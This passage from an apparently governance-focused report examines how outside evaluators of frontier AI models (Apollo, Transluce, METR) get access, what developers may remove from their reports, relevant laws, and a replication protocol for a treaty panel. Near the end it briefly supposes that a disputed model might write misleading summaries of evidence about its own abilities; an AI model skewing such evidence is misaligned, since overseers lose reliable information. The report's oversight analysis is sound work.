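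Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty panel should ask for that version, since the public one could be accurate about every released model but omit a more dangerous internal one.

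Apollo's terms with OpenAI draw a useful distinction between evidence and findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apollo says that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms protect the public from reports that silently omit unfavorable findings, but readers still can't check a finding, favorable or not, if the evidence for it has been removed.

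Under a further term, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A panel would lose a lot under this rule, because the company would decide whether to confirm an engineer's remark that the model "usually gets in if we give it another day". OpenAI can reasonably say that staff sometimes repeat rumours, but a panel could deal with that by questioning the engineer in private.

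### The argument over access

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI hadn't delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an outsider hasn't thought to ask about. If staff who aren't on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

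OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Developers in general also have reasons to restrict access, since transcripts may contain working attacks or customers' data, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use right away, provided it has a fixed end and the panel gets the report immediately.

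*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that working inside a company can give outsiders deeper access under stronger security controls, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, a standard by which a single six-week visit is a small start.

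By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale sided with Apollo, saying the access was too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

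Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. But they know about the dispute only because Apollo kept the right to discuss its working conditions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. Without that right, an assessor might have had to publish a thin report and let readers assume it was thorough.

### Anthropic, Accenture and METR

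Kalkar and colleagues describe how Anthropic followed its September promise by partnering with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A large consulting firm can supply staff and procedures that a small non-profit can't. But it may also hope for more business from AI companies, so a panel should ask what else Accenture sells to Anthropic and its competitors.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found both companies had sought control over what outside auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved its new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. A general right of approval is more worrying than a right to remove specified secrets, because it lets a company block a whole report without saying which secret it is protecting.

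METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, who needed the plant to hire them again, but METR still depends on companies for future access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

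METR has published uncomfortable results despite this dependence. Its November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field, as NPR notes, and led to calls for new regulation. That is some evidence of METR's independence, but readers can't tell from a published report what a company didn't let METR include.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

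The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers found 211 adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible safety hazard, and judged 179 of them to involve significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public company response that was specific, proportionate and linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

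The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders, counts as having made no response. Companies may also have had good reasons to think some of the findings were wrong. The figure does show how rarely anyone can tell from the public record whether a company ignored a finding, acted on it, or had good reason to reject it.

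For the treaty panel, then, a developer's silence about an outside test is almost no evidence of whether the test was right. The panel should require the developer to reply in writing to each adverse finding and disclose any change it made to the model. If the developer changed the model, the panel also needs access to the earlier version, or its experts may test the repaired model and wrongly conclude that the outside testers made a mistake.

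### What the rules require

Governments have started to regulate outside testing, but most of the rules were not yet in operation in late 2026.

| Rule | What it does | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 813 | Lets organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods apply for state designation as independent verifiers | Passed September 2026; verifiers need the designation by 2028 |
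| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risk | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risks, with some exceptions | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| White House Accord | Commits six companies to hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |

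Kalkar and colleagues point out that California's law doesn't require any developer to get an evaluation. The law might help a panel judge an evaluator's qualifications, but it won't produce evidence by itself. Illinois's law will produce annual audits, though these can easily miss a model that a company builds and replaces within months. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

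Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies should give outside evaluators the access they need, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could become important while so few organisations can do this work, so a panel should ask the company to show how it searched.

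The Accord has the nearest deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are supposed to hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors, much as the plants in Gujarat did. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the Accord with a narrow pilot that wouldn't help a panel decide whether a model was over a threshold.

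### Repeating a test without giving away the secrets

Developers often say they can't let outsiders repeat a test without exposing trade secrets or dangerous information. Chemical-weapons inspectors face a similar problem, because a factory may have legitimate commercial secrets and the inspected state may not trust the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state can keep part of any sample inspectors take. If the sample needs analysis elsewhere, at least two approved laboratories must examine it. The laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests, and inspectors can mix in control samples whose contents they know.

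The method has worked in a dispute between hostile states. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a nerve agent and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons collected their own samples and took portions of the British ones. Their laboratories confirmed Britain's identification. The public summary left out the chemical's name and structure, which went into a classified report for the member states, including Russia. The laboratories didn't establish who had used the poison.

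Medical researchers have dealt with secrecy by reanalysing the original data. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. The original paper had reported that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated. The manufacturer gave the new team access to patients' records through a secure remote system that kept the data under its control. The team found that paroxetine was no more effective than the placebo and had caused more harm than the original paper suggested. But the system was slow and awkward, and the team examined the detailed case forms of only 93 patients. An AI developer could similarly make a secure room for outside testers almost useless by supplying a slow computer or allowing only two hours of access a day.

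A panel could combine the two methods. Two teams could test the AI model in turn while it stays on one set of locked computers. The model can't be divided between them like a soil sample, because every copy is the complete product and anyone who stole one could run it.

1. At the start of the case, the developer publishes a hash of the model file. The panel's experts recompute it on the machine that will run the test.
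2. An independent body brings sealed tasks, and the experts don't take the model away.
3. Each state nominates a team, and each team uses its own prompts and tools on the same model. Both also test older models of known ability without being told which model is which.
4. The panel and both states' cleared experts read the full transcripts. The public gets the scores and the reasoning, without usable attack steps.

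The controls in step 3 would expose a team that marked every model as dangerous or every model as safe. If the teams' scores differ, the panel can look at the more successful team's methods and let the other team try them. A verified success by either team counts, even if the other failed.

It is probably hardest to guarantee that the computers are really running the model in the file. Large models need specialised equipment, and the developer's engineers may be the only people who can operate it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. An adjudicator should be careful with such summaries, because somebody has to check that nothing important is missing, and the model whose ability is in dispute shouldn't write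 them.

### Questions to ask of any outside report

An adjudicator could put these questions to the testers, the developer and whoever submitted the report.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
| --- | --- |
| Did the test measure the disputed ability? | The testers studied the model's honesty or the company's procedures |
| Which version did they test? | The released product, when the dispute concerns an internal model |
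| Who chose the organisation and approved its staff? | The developer, with no reasons given for rejecting anyone |
| Who paid, and who supplied the computers? | A party to the dispute, especially one that can end the arrangement |
| Does the tester, its government or its funder gain from the answer? | Yes, and the report doesn't mention it |
| Were the safeguards off, and could the testers change the set-up? | The model refused many tasks, or the developer fixed the prompts and tools |
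| How much time did they have, and how many attempts did they make? | A few days and a handful of attempts, followed by a firm "below" |
| Did they register the plan and keep every run? | They can produce only the runs in the report |
| What did they ask for and not get? | They aren't free to say |
| Who could change, delay or block the report? | The developer had to approve it |
| What did the developer remove? | Evidence for the main conclusion, which the panel can't see either |
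| Has anybody else repeated the decisive result? | No, and the developer won't allow it |

A reader shouldn't add the answers into a total score, because the same weakness can matter a lot for one conclusion and little for another. In the treaty case, the outside team's limited access would seriously weaken a finding of "below" but matters much less for its actual finding of "above". But if the team can't produce transcripts of the attack, its independence from the developer won't make up for that.
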